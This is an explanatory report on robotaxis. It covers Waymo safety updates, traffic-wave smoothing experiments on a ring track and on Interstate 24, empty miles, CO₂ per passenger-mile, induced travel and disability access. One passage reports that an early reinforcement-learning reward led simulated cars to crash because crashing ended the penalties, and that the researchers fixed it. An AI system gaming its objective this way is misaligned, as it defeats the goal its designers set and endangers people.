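A convincing study would probably combine simulation with a random rollout. Researchers could use simulation to identify which component matters, then use the rollout to check whether the predicted change appears on the road. Agreement between the two would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

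### Does adaptation itself save lives?

A model can't drive without training before deployment, but that doesn't show that continued learning after deployment has made Waymo's cars safer. The best evidence that it has comes from individual faults. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, so its updates may eventually have fixed that problem. But an earlier update had caused the fault, and a fair estimate of the benefit has to count the failures that updates introduce as well as those they remove.

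Whether adaptation itself reduces deaths is even harder to test. Waymo's cars have had about three crashes involving a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles. At that rate, detecting a 20% improvement between two software releases would take more than 30 billion miles with each. Any claim that adaptation itself saves lives therefore relies on simulation, or on assuming that fatal crashes change in line with less serious ones.

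Waymo's record can justify keeping a service that has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even if nobody knows how much of that advantage comes from learning. But this uncertainty makes it harder to justify a risky update, or learning during a trip, by claiming that adaptation has already been shown to improve safety. It is also a poor reason to ban updates, because a ban would leave known faults unfixed too.

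## Does smoother automated driving cut fuel use and emissions?

Most research on whether smoother automated driving saves fuel focuses on stop-and-go waves, the slowdowns that travel backward through dense traffic. A few well-controlled cars can weaken these waves, but how much fuel this saves on a real freeway is still uncertain.

### How a wave forms and how one car absorbs it

In dense traffic, one driver braking slightly can start a stop-and-go wave, even without a crash, bottleneck or lane change. The driver behind reacts a moment late, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to brake harder. Each following driver brakes harder still, until one has to stop. Cars then leave the front of the queue while others join the back, so the stoppage moves backward along the road. Every car that reaches it loses energy as heat in the brakes, then burns fuel to regain speed.

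One car can absorb the wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic instead of copying the car ahead. If the car ahead alternates between 10 metres per second for 20 seconds and 5 metres per second for 20 seconds, a car that holds a steady 7.5 metres per second falls 50 metres further behind in the fast half and makes up that distance in the slow half. It covers the same distance in the same time without braking, so the drivers behind it have no slowdown to react to.

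The car must also avoid hitting the one in front. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, describe a controller called FollowerStopper that handles this with a fixed rule. It aims for a target speed, U, and continually calculates three threshold gaps:

threshold = base gap + (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

The base gaps are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres, and the matching decelerations are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m/s². If the car is closing on the one ahead at 3 metres per second, the thresholds are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres, and the rule works like this:

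| Gap to the car ahead | Commanded speed |
| --- | --- |
| More than 15 m | U |
| 9.75 to 15 m | Between the speed of the car ahead and U |
| 7.5 to 9.75 m | Between zero and the speed of the car ahead |
| 7.5 m or less | Zero |

Within the two middle bands, the commanded speed rises in proportion to the gap. With a target of 7.5 metres per second, a car ahead doing 4.5 and a gap of 12 metres, the command is

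4.5 + (7.5 − 4.5) × (12 − 9.75) ÷ (15 − 9.75) ≈ 5.8 metres per second.

The rule reacts to traffic, but it contains no learned model.

### One controlled car on a ring

Stern and colleagues tested this on a circular track 260 metres around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Waves appeared in every trial. One car then began to smooth the traffic, while devices in all the cars logged fuel use. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control:

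| Trial | Cars | Who or what set the controlled car's speed | Fuel use before, litres per 100 km | Fuel use after, litres per 100 km | Change in fuel use | Change in traffic flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 21 | FollowerStopper | 24.6 | 14.1 | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| B | 21 | A trained human driver | 21.8 | 17.0 | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| C | 22 | A controller that estimated the average speed itself | 29.0 | 20.9 | −28.1% | −2.5% |

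The often-quoted saving of about 42% comes from Trial A. The researchers raised the target speed in steps, and 7.5 metres per second worked best because it almost exactly matched the traffic's speed. At 8 metres per second the controlled car was too fast for the traffic and the wave came back. It faded when they returned to 7.5, then reappeared after the human driver took back control of the speed. Hard braking rose from 0.31 to 2.95 events per car per kilometre.

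This is good evidence that the controller caused the improvement, since the cars, drivers and track stayed the same throughout. But the 42% figure comes from comparing the best controlled period with the worst uncontrolled one. The average saving while FollowerStopper was on was about a third. Fuel use in the best period was only 19% lower than in the last stretch of the trial, after control had stopped.

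Ring tests also exaggerate stop-and-go traffic. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) notes that they had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as freeways usually have. Drivers could not change lanes, and in trials A and B someone outside the car chose the target speed.

In Trial B, a practiced human driver with a speedometer cut fuel use by 22%, so much of the benefit credited to automation comes from the driving style. Automation makes that style easier to keep up for hours and to copy to thousands of cars.

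### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers called CIRCLES tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It used 100 cars, most of them Nissan Rogues (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). Recruited drivers steered, while the system controlled only the cars' speed, mainly by changing the settings of the factory-fitted adaptive cruise control.

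The control system had two layers. A central server, the "speed planner", estimated traffic conditions along the road and sent each car a target speed. It combined reports from the cars with commercial traffic data, which were about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of roughly half a mile. Software in each car then decided how to follow the target in the traffic around it.

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, explain the learned controller that most of the cars used. (Kathy Jang, the first author, is not the Doyeon Jang who studied crash types and insurance.) Its inputs were:

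- the car's speed and its recent accelerations
- the planner's target speed and the largest gap it recommended
- whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead
- the current speed and gap settings of the cruise control.

Below 60 mph the controller also received its recent speeds and requests, and the target speeds for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 kilometre ahead. It did not receive the exact distance to the next car, because that wasn't available on some car models. The factory cruise control still used its own radar to keep a safe distance. The controller output a new speed setting and one of three gap settings, equivalent to about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds.

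The team trained the controller by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward at each moment of

reward = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃F − c₄P.

Here a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, and F is the average fuel use of the car and the vehicles following it. P is 1 if the gap is outside the allowed range and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set how much each penalty matters.

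The team revised the reward several times. An early version penalised only acceleration and the car's own fuel use, and the simulated cars learned to leave huge gaps and to crash, because a crash ended the penalties. The crashes stopped after the team also penalised the fuel used by 24 cars behind and made the controller plan over a longer period. The team then loaded the network into the real cars, so this was another test of software trained before the drive.

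### What the cameras recorded

Cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded about 600,000 partial vehicle trajectories each morning. On Monday the cars ran ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the fleet off the road. Server faults affected the planner on Wednesday and Thursday, so Friday was the only day all 100 cars ran with those faults fixed.

Jang and colleagues found that vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and had lower estimated fuel consumption than those further back. In slower traffic on one Friday, a measure of how much speeds and accelerations varied was 29% smaller within 300 metres behind a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres behind it.

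Those patterns are consistent with smoothing but don't prove it. Jang and colleagues say they could not know what traffic would have done without the controlled cars, and that days differed too much to compare. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly on average. The fuel figure measures fuel burned per second, which can be lower for a slower car even if it uses just as much per mile. The fuel estimates came from a model applied to the camera data, whereas the ring experiment recorded fuel use inside each car.

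A smaller part of the test gives clearer evidence of smoothing. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) studied a single Toyota RAV4 during Wednesday's rush hour, using a different controller that was not trained by machine learning. Speed variance over the 1.4 kilometres behind the RAV4 was 50% lower than among the cars in front, which it could not have affected. The effect was strongest within the first few hundred metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back.

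If cars in a slow lane are about 30 metres apart, a 600-metre stretch holds about 20 cars. This matches the estimate in Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* that one car could influence up to 20 around it. It also suggests that about one car in 20, or 5%, in each lane would need the controller to keep waves from re-forming. Hayat and colleagues expected controlled cars to make up only 1% to 3% of traffic in the Nashville test.

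### Why the published savings differ

Ji and colleagues' survey of earlier research credits the 100-car test with a 12% to 16% cut in carbon dioxide. The group's simulations produced both higher and lower figures:

| Evidence | Conditions | Fuel saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100-car road test, as listed by Ji and colleagues | Morning rush hour on Interstate 24 | 12% to 16% |
| Simulation by Jang and colleagues | Strong wave, 4% of cars controlled | 17% to 23% |
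| Simulation by Jang and colleagues | Bottleneck, 4% of cars controlled | 3% |
| Simulation by Jang and colleagues | Free-flowing traffic, 4% of cars controlled | None |
| Simulation by Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Trips with many waves, 4% of cars controlled | Over 15% |

The three rows for Jang and colleagues' simulations give fuel per mile, converted from their miles-per-gallon figures for the controller used on the road. They show that most of the disagreement comes from differences in traffic conditions. A controller can save little fuel where there are no waves, and it can't do much about a queue at a bottleneck. *Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, a paper on the speed planner, also reports an average saving of over 15%, but for simulated congestion.

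The simulations probably overstate how much fuel the controllers save. Lichtlé and colleagues simulated a single lane, based fuel use on one petrol car, and modelled human drivers with a formula that makes waves grow whenever traffic is slower than 18 metres per second (about 40 mph). Their saving of over 15% therefore applies to traffic with many waves, and drivers would save less over a whole commute. The 12% to 16% figure is closer to real conditions, but it depends on which vehicles are used for comparison, because there are no data from the same mornings without the controllers.

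### A calculated potential for carbon dioxide

Ji and colleagues estimated how much less carbon dioxide a car would have emitted if it had driven more smoothly through real traffic, rather than testing a controller. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from traffic speeds measured on the same stretch of Interstate 24 on weekday mornings over nine weeks in 2024. They kept only the trips that averaged under 50 mph.

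For each trip, they calculated a smoother one with the same start, finish and travel time. The calculation chose the path that made this total as small as possible:

Σ(speed − average speed)² + λ × Σ(acceleration)²,

where λ sets how much weight goes to gentle acceleration. The smooth car could never get ahead of the original one, since that might put it inside the vehicle in front. Nor could it fall more than a set distance behind. The researchers then ran both trips through MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's emissions model.

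With the gap limited to 0.1 mile (about 160 metres), carbon dioxide from petrol cars fell by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides fell by 29% to 36%. The average daily reduction in carbon dioxide ranged from about 2.5% to 17.5%, and was smallest on a day when a crash or other incident closed several lanes. Smoothing helped most when traffic waves were mild, because a car can avoid a long, deep slowdown only by dropping far behind the car ahead.

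Trucks could save much more, about 26% to 32%, because accelerating a heavy vehicle takes a lot of energy. Driverless trucks already haul freight on freeways, so it may be better to start with them than with robotaxis.

All these percentages are potential savings. No car drove the smoother paths, and the calculation used data from the whole trip, whereas a real controller has to predict when the next wave will arrive. The calculation could also underestimate the savings, because it used average traffic speeds, which hide some individual drivers' harsh acceleration, and left out any benefit to the cars behind.

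That last omission matters a great deal for total emissions. If 4% of cars each cut their carbon dioxide by 12% and no other cars benefited, emissions from that traffic would fall by only about 0.5%. A 12% cut overall would require either nearly every car to drive this way or the controlled cars to smooth the traffic behind them, as on the ring. The saving also applies only in congestion, so if a car burns a quarter of its annual fuel there, a 12% cut in that portion reduces its yearly total by 3%.

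### Cut-ins and electric cars

A gap of 160 metres, which takes 12 seconds to cover at 30 mph, tempts other drivers to cut in. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier road tests, some drivers cut in and impatient ones tailgated. Each cut-in shortens the gap, and the controlled car has to slow down to restore it, which can start a new wave.

Lichtlé and colleagues added cut-ins to their simulation, using lane changes recorded on Interstate 24. The controlled cars still smoothed the traffic, but less than without cut-ins. Traffic flow improved, though, because other cars filled the gaps.

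Small gaps may be the best compromise. In Ji and colleagues' calculation, limiting the gap to 0.02 mile (32 metres) still cut carbon dioxide emissions by 6% to 11%. This was at least half the reduction from a half-mile gap, and a small gap is far more practical in rush hour.

Electric cars gain less from smoother driving, because their motors recover some of the energy when they slow down. A 1,500 kg car moving at 30 mph has about 135 kilojoules of kinetic energy. A petrol car that stops with its brakes loses all of it. If an electric car puts 60% back into the battery, it loses 54 kilojoules, and it burns no fuel while it waits. Ji and colleagues modelled only petrol and diesel vehicles, so their percentages don't apply to an electric fleet.

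Smoother driving can still save some energy. *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) describes track tests in which petrol and electric cars interacted with simulated traffic. By anticipating the vehicle ahead, the cars improved energy economy by up to 30% compared with a model of human driving. A smoothly driven electric car could also reduce the fuel used by petrol cars behind it, though that benefit will shrink too as more of those cars become electric.

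### How an on-off test could settle the size of the saving

The Nashville team changed what the cars did from day to day, so differences in weather and traffic could also have affected the results. Switching the controllers on and off at random within each morning would largely avoid this problem.

Suppose researchers divide the mornings into 15-minute blocks, and average fuel use per mile varies by 20% from block to block. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving, they would need

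2 × 2.8² × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63 blocks

with the controllers on and 63 with them off, or about eight mornings of four hours. Leaving time between blocks for old waves to clear would add several more. By comparison, detecting a 20% drop in injury crashes between two Waymo releases would take about 530 million miles on each.

The test would also let researchers identify what caused the change, which they can rarely do with crash data. Only the controller would differ between the two conditions, while the sensors, cars and drivers stayed the same. Researchers could also measure what the learning adds by comparing a learned controller with a fixed rule such as FollowerStopper. They would have to count fuel use across the whole road, including any cars that changed lanes to get around the controlled ones.

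### Do robotaxis drive this way?

There is no good evidence that commercial automated driving systems smooth out traffic waves. Lee and colleagues note that commercial driver-assistance systems are designed mainly for safety and comfort, and less for the efficiency of traffic as a whole. Ordinary adaptive cruise control can even pass waves on to the cars behind. A robotaxi may accelerate gently for its passengers' comfort, but to smooth a wave it must deliberately fall back when the car ahead speeds up.

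Robotaxis also do most of their driving on city streets, while the waves in these studies form in dense freeway traffic. Traffic lights cause many of the stops on city streets, and leaving a wider gap to the car ahead doesn't prevent those stops.

Wave smoothing also does not require a driverless car. The Nashville cars had human drivers and slightly modified cruise control, so a carmaker could offer the same feature in ordinary cars. Until a robotaxi company tests its cars with smoothing on and off, the Nashville savings are evidence for a kind of cruise control, and the emissions case for robotaxis depends more on their power source, their computers' electricity use and the extra miles they drive.

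## Do empty miles and extra trips cancel the gains?

The optimistic climate case for robotaxis depends on small electric cars. In a 2015 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Jeffery Greenblatt and Samveg Saxena imagined a driverless fleet that sends a tiny car to someone travelling alone and a larger one only to a group. They estimated that in 2030 such a taxi would emit 87% to 94% less greenhouse gas per mile than an ordinary 2014 car. The savings would come from smaller vehicles, cleaner electricity, and heavy use that makes an expensive battery worth buying.

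A saving per mile can disappear if the taxis drive many miles empty, or if people use them for trips they would otherwise have made by bus, on foot or not at all. According to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*, MIT researchers claimed in 2014 that ride-hailing services such as Uber could reduce car ownership and traffic. Two of them later backed away from that claim after evidence showed that ride-hailing had increased traffic and carbon dioxide emissions, partly because cheap rides encouraged extra trips. They thought robotaxis would probably have the same effect.

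### Almost half of Waymo's miles are empty

California makes robotaxi companies report their mileage in three parts: waiting for a request or repositioning, driving to a pick-up, and carrying a passenger. The first two are empty miles. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025. They cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles, and the cars carried a passenger for 53.6% of those miles.

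Waymo's cars drove 64% of their miles empty in the first month, 51.5% in January 2024 and 44.3% in September 2025, according to The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*. The share has stayed between about 43% and 45% since mid-2025, even though the service kept growing. A larger fleet shortened the drive to each pick-up, but the share of miles that cars drove while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. These waiting miles are about two-thirds of all empty miles.

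David Zipper, a transport writer, complained in Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* that industry insiders had assured him empty miles would fall to very low levels. Abdelhalim was less surprised, because robotaxis have to spread out across the city from depots, while human drivers start from homes already spread across it.

Waymo's mileage suggests that its cars are probably stationary for a good part of the wait between passengers, although according to Streetsblog California, reporting from San Francisco and other cities suggests that waiting cars drive around more or less aimlessly. At the end of 2025 a Waymo car drove about 2.8 empty miles per trip and spent about 18 minutes between passengers. Without the drive to the pick-up, two-thirds of those miles remain, which over 18 minutes is an average of about 6 mph. If the 18 minutes include that drive, the average is still only about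 9 mph. This fits an estimate by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans that California's robotaxis spend 58% of their empty time parked. Abdelhalim has written that none of the waiting took place in designated parking spaces, but both could be right if the cars mostly stop at ordinary kerbs.

More parking could cut empty miles, but estimates of how much differ widely. In Streetsblog USA's *We Have More in Common With Urbanists Than You Might Think* (2026), a Waymo policy manager cites modelling by two University of California campuses in which kerbside parking cut empty miles by more than 60%. Waymo funded this work, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *Op-Ed* (2026). The model compared parking with a ban that forced about 1,700 cars in San Francisco to circle. Circling added over 200,000 kilometres a day, or about 73 miles per car. Real cars already park much of the time,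 so more parking would cut their empty miles by less. Argonne National Laboratory's *Rideshare Empty VMT Reduction* (2024) gives a reduction of 25% for dense parts of Austin, where passengers waited 18% longer for a ride.

Another remedy is to charge for road use. In Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Abdelhalim proposes a per-mile fee for commercial fleets, which pay no petrol tax. Waymo replies that it already has a reason to avoid empty miles because it pays for the electricity and wear. But it doesn't pay for the delay its empty cars cause other drivers, which a fee could cover.

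### Human drivers also travel empty

Abdelhalim cites earlier research in which ride-hailing drivers drove more than 40% of their miles without a passenger. Compared with that figure, Waymo drives about the same share of its miles empty as the services it competes with.

Robotaxis could increase driving in New York. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026) summarises the Hunter College and Open Plans report, which found that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for every passenger mile. For Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York, the figure is 0.49. At those rates, each passenger mile would take 1.71 miles of driving instead of 1.49, or 14.8% more. If 2,000 robotaxis replaced no existing trips in the city, they would add 293,800 miles a day. Because parking is scarce, they might be parked for only 25% of their empty time, which would add another 62,000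 miles a day.

Waymo objects that the comparison mixes two places, which is a fair criticism of the 14.8% figure. Cars travel less far between passengers where demand is dense, and New York is much denser than California, so Waymo's share of empty miles would probably be lower in New York. A better test would compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same city and month, including the miles those drivers travel between home and work.

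### Emissions per passenger-mile

Empty miles matter for the climate because the taxi uses energy on them without moving anyone. The emissions from carrying one person one mile are

emissions per passenger-mile = (energy per vehicle-mile × carbon per unit of energy) ÷ passenger-miles per vehicle-mile.

Waymo's California trips carry 1.4 passengers on average. If that average is the same for long and short trips, the cars provide 0.536 × 1.4 ≈ 0.75 passenger-miles for every mile they drive. A private car carrying an average of 1.5 people, including the driver, provides 1.5, twice as many.

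The table uses round figures for US conditions. A petrol car travels 25 miles per gallon, and each gallon releases 8.9 kg of carbon dioxide. An electric car uses 0.30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per mile, and generating each kWh releases 0.37 kg. The last row adds a driving computer that draws 840 watts at an average speed of 15 mph:

| Vehicle | Grams of CO₂ per vehicle-mile | Passenger-miles per vehicle-mile | Grams of CO₂ per passenger-mile |
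| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private petrol car | 356 | 1.5 | 237 |
| Private electric car | 111 | 1.5 | 74 |
| Electric robotaxi, driving only | 111 | 0.75 | 148 |
| Electric robotaxi with its computer | 132 | 0.75 | 176 |

The robotaxi emits about 26% less per passenger-mile than the petrol car, but 2.4 times as much as the private electric car. Most of its advantage over petrol comes from running on a battery, which doesn't require automated driving.

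Robotaxis compare more favorably with human-driven ride-hailing. A 25-mpg petrol car that is empty for 40% of its miles and carries an average of 1.4 passengers on the rest emits about 424 grams per passenger-mile, and a 50-mpg hybrid emits about 212. Both figures are higher than the robotaxi's. The robotaxi does not have this advantage if the human driver's car is electric.

Vehicle size changes the result as much as Greenblatt and Saxena expected. Including the electricity for its computer, a small robotaxi that used 0.20 kWh per mile would emit 126 grams per passenger-mile. A heavy one that used 0.45 kWh would emit 250 grams, slightly more than the private petrol car. Waymo has so far used full-size cars, although Tesla's two-seat Cybercab is closer to the original idea of a small robotaxi. If the grid emitted half as much carbon per kWh, every electric figure would halve. These figures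 exclude emissions from making the cars or producing their fuel.

### What the computer uses

*Computers that power self-driving cars could be a huge driver* (Zewe, 2023) describes the MIT study that produced the 840-watt figure. Soumya Sudhakar and two colleagues calculated that the computers in a billion driverless cars, each using 840 watts for an hour of driving a day, would cause about as much greenhouse gas emissions as all the world's data centres did at the time, roughly 0.3% of the global total. In over 90% of their scenarios, each computer had to use less than 1.2 kilowatts to keep emissions below that level.

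A computer uses energy by the hour, so its cost per mile is its power divided by the car's speed:

0.84 kW ÷ 15 mph = 0.056 kWh per mile.

That adds 19% to the energy the car uses to drive. At 30 mph it would add about 9%. A 2-kilowatt computer at 15 mph would add 44% and raise the robotaxi's emissions to about 214 grams per passenger-mile, still below the private petrol car's. If the computer keeps running while the car is parked between passengers, it uses more energy per mile driven.

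The one hour of driving a day in Sudhakar's MIT scenario suits private cars. Waymo's California cars averaged about 46,700 miles each in 2025, or 128 miles a day, if the whole fleet was in service. At 15 mph that takes more than eight hours, so each robotaxi's computer would use over eight times as much energy as one in Sudhakar's scenario, though a city would need fewer robotaxis than private cars. The study leaves out the sensors' electricity. Its results also depend on a guess about how quickly hardware would improve, so it is better evidence of what designers need to achieve than of today's emissions.

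### Which trips do robotaxis replace?

A robotaxi that emits less than a petrol car saves carbon only when it replaces a petrol car trip. A passenger who would have walked adds the full 176 grams per mile, as does one who would have taken the bus, because the bus still runs. On the figures above, 74% of the robotaxi's passenger-miles would have to replace private petrol car travel for emissions to break even (176 ÷ 237).

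The best evidence on how robotaxi riders would otherwise travel comes from ride-hailing with human drivers. Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024) reports a University of California, Davis survey of riders in three California regions. In 2018 and 2019, 47% of their trips replaced transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and almost 6% were trips they would not otherwise have made. The remaining 47% or so replaced other car travel. If robotaxis replaced the same mix of trips, and all of that car travel was in private petrol cars, they would avoid about 112 grams of emissions for every 176 grams they produced, so total emissions would rise. However, the survey is old, and many of today's robotaxi riders would otherwise take an Uber.

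Recent evidence suggests that Waymo is replacing some trips with Uber and Lyft drivers, but how many is unclear. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. Waymo may have taken some of their passengers, but other changes in the market could also explain the decline.

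Receipts from individual riders suggest that Waymo leads to extra trips. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026 in three Waymo markets. The 268 Uber users who started using Waymo in between increased their average number of ride-hailing trips, across all services, from 22.8 to 25.3. Among Uber users who never used Waymo, the average fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Uber trips fell by almost the same percentage in both groups, so there is no sign that Waymo displaced them. But the adopters chose to try Waymo and were already unusually heavy users of ride-hailing. Some may have had a new job or less access to a car, and would have taken more rides anyway.

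Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, largely avoid that problem. They studied an Asian ride-hailing platform where customers could agree to take either a robotaxi or a regular car and got whichever was available, so some got a robotaxi by chance. They compared how travel changed among customers who got a robotaxi and those who got a regular car, and found that a robotaxi ride led to 23.2% more weekly rides on the platform. Requests that excluded robotaxis also rose, by 10.2%.

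Part of this growth came from customers who switched some trips from rival platforms, which adds nothing to traffic. But customers who used only this platform also took more rides where robotaxis were available. The data can't show whether they would otherwise have driven, taken the bus or not travelled, and the increase may fade if the novelty wears off.

To estimate total travel, researchers still rely mainly on models. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly combined 25 studies and found an average increase of 5.95% in total miles. The increase was about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for private ones, which might drive home empty after dropping off their owners. A 6% increase would outweigh the roughly 3% yearly fuel saving that smoother driving in congestion might bring.

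Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, objects that most of those studies are simulations that assume automation makes travel cheaper or less tiresome, and so build in the extra miles they predict. He points instead to Waymo's empty share, which fell from about 63% to 44%. His criticism of the models is fair, and 5.95% is far more precise than the evidence behind it. But the empty share can't settle the question either, because a fleet could become more efficient on every trip while also leading people to take many more trips.

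Studies of Uber's effect on public transport also conflict, so robotaxis may draw riders away from transit in one city and bring them to stations in another. In September 2026 Waymo announced discounts for Bay Area customers who also use transit. Rudick (2026) writes in *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* that the discounts could help regional rail, but that advocates don't consider them a substitute for good bus service.

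### Could extra miles cancel the safety gain?

Zipper argues that empty miles seem to counteract the companies' safety claims. For injuries, they would have to be far more numerous than they are. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, so the number of injury crashes stays the same only if

robotaxi miles ÷ human miles replaced = 3.77 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 5.6.

Waymo makes a weaker claim on its safety page, saying that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to produce a net increase in crashes. This confuses an 80% reduction in the crash rate with the increase in miles needed to cancel it. To cancel the reduction, robotaxis would have to drive 5.6 times the human miles they replaced. Total mileage would therefore have to rise by about 460% if they replaced all human driving, but by only 4.6% if they replaced 1% of it.

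Empty miles use up part of that margin. With a passenger on board for 53.6% of the distance, a robotaxi drives about 1.9 miles to replace one mile in a private car. It drives only about 1.1 miles for each mile by a human ride-hailing driver who is empty 40% of the time. If only 47% of its trips replace driving, as in the Davis survey, the ratio for private cars rises to about 4.0. The table applies these ratios to Waymo's injury rates and to the rates IIHS found for all crashes that people would typically report. It assumes that replaced and new trips are equally long:

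| What the robotaxi trips replace | Robotaxi miles per human mile replaced | Change in injury crashes | Change in all reportable crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human ride-hailing only | 1.1 | −80% | −65% |
| Private car trips only | 1.9 | −67% | −41% |
| The Davis survey's mix | 4.0 | −29% | +25% |

Injury crashes fall in every row, but by much less than 82% when many of the trips are new or replace walking and transit. Total crashes rise in the last row. Injury crashes would also rise only if fewer than about a third of the trips replaced driving.

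These results depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. Hunter College researchers first claimed that Waymo was less safe than New York's for-hire drivers, but retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious errors, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026). In the revised version, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than those drivers, which lowers the break-even ratio from 5.6 to about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38). If robotaxis replaced only for-hire trips and drove 14.8% further to do it, injury crashes would still fall by about 56%. But if they drove four miles for each for-hire mile they replaced, injury crashes would rise by about half.

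## Who gains mobility?

An extra robotaxi trip adds emissions, but it may take someone to a job or a doctor they could not otherwise reach. A mobility gap is the set of trips that people need to make but cannot because of disability, age, income or where they live. Robotaxis narrow this gap only if the people affected can book, board and afford them, and live where they run.

*Understanding Mode Choice Behavior of People with Disabilities* (2025) found that disabled people in Utah made 18.6% fewer trips on average than other people. Some of the gap reflects age rather than unmet need, because 28% of the disabled group were 65 or older, compared with 11% of everyone else, and retired people have fewer places they have to go. The causes also overlap. About 29% of the disabled group had low household incomes, twice the share among other people, and a quarter had no driving licence. Driverless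 cars would let people travel without a licence, but they wouldn't help those who can't afford the fare.

### No driver to refuse the dog

Blind people who travel with guide dogs have the clearest case for robotaxis. In *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence*, Stanley (2025), who is blind and directs advocacy at the American Council of the Blind, describes refusals by ride-hailing drivers as "a weekly, if not daily, indignity". The Americans with Disabilities Act already prohibits such refusals, but that doesn't help much when a driver sees the dog and pulls away. On a trip to the West Coast, Stanley took a Waymo without having to argue. "When you don't have a driver, there's no driver to say no," she says in The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

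Other blind riders in the same article value being alone. Some visually impaired women also feel safer without a driver they can't see.

The National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat* describes a blind man's 14-mile commute across Phoenix by Waymo. His phone gives the car's direction and its distance in feet, and he can make the car honk or play a melody. During the ride, a voice announces each turn and explains delays. He still needs good cane skills, because Waymo has dropped him in alleys, near dumpsters and across a busy street from his destination. Even with a setting meant to limit walking, he has sometimes had to walk nearly a quarter of a mile. He can't use the car's touchscreen without sighted help, or move the pick-up point on the app's map by himself.

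These accounts show that some blind people use robotaxis for real journeys, including commuting, but not how many do. Waymo has given money to some of the organisations that praise it, and the National Federation of the Blind discloses that the company sponsors its events. These ties are a reason to be careful with general praise, but they cast little doubt on the point about guide dogs, which follows from there being no driver. The Federation also published its complaints alongside its thanks.

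### Wheelchairs need more than a driverless car

Wheelchair users have gained much less. In June 2026, the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, told the US transport department that companies running fully driverless robotaxis offered no wheelchair-accessible ones. None of the companies it had interviewed planned to design or build one (*NCD Letter to DOT OCR on WAV Ground Transportation*, 2026).

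The law also does less for riders who need wheelchair-accessible cars. Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* explains that companies may not turn away riders with service animals or refuse to stow mobility aids, but that the ADA doesn't require any company to buy accessible cars. Removing the driver therefore ends refusals of guide dogs, but it doesn't make the cars wheelchair accessible.

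Removing the driver can even make travel harder for some wheelchair users. Someone with a folding wheelchair may be able to move into an ordinary car seat but need a driver to lift the chair into the boot. A person who stays in a powered wheelchair needs a ramp and a way to fasten the chair down. A driverless van would have to deploy the ramp and secure the chair automatically, or carry an attendant whose wages would cancel much of the saving from automation.

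Most companies send wheelchair users to a service with human drivers. In August 2026 Nevada's transport regulator allowed Waymo to deploy 1,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas. Days later Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, filed an emergency petition against the decision, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026). News From The States reports that state rules let a company without an accessible vehicle direct the passenger to another provider "if available". Waymo said it would comply and was looking at ways to go further, but did not describe its plan.

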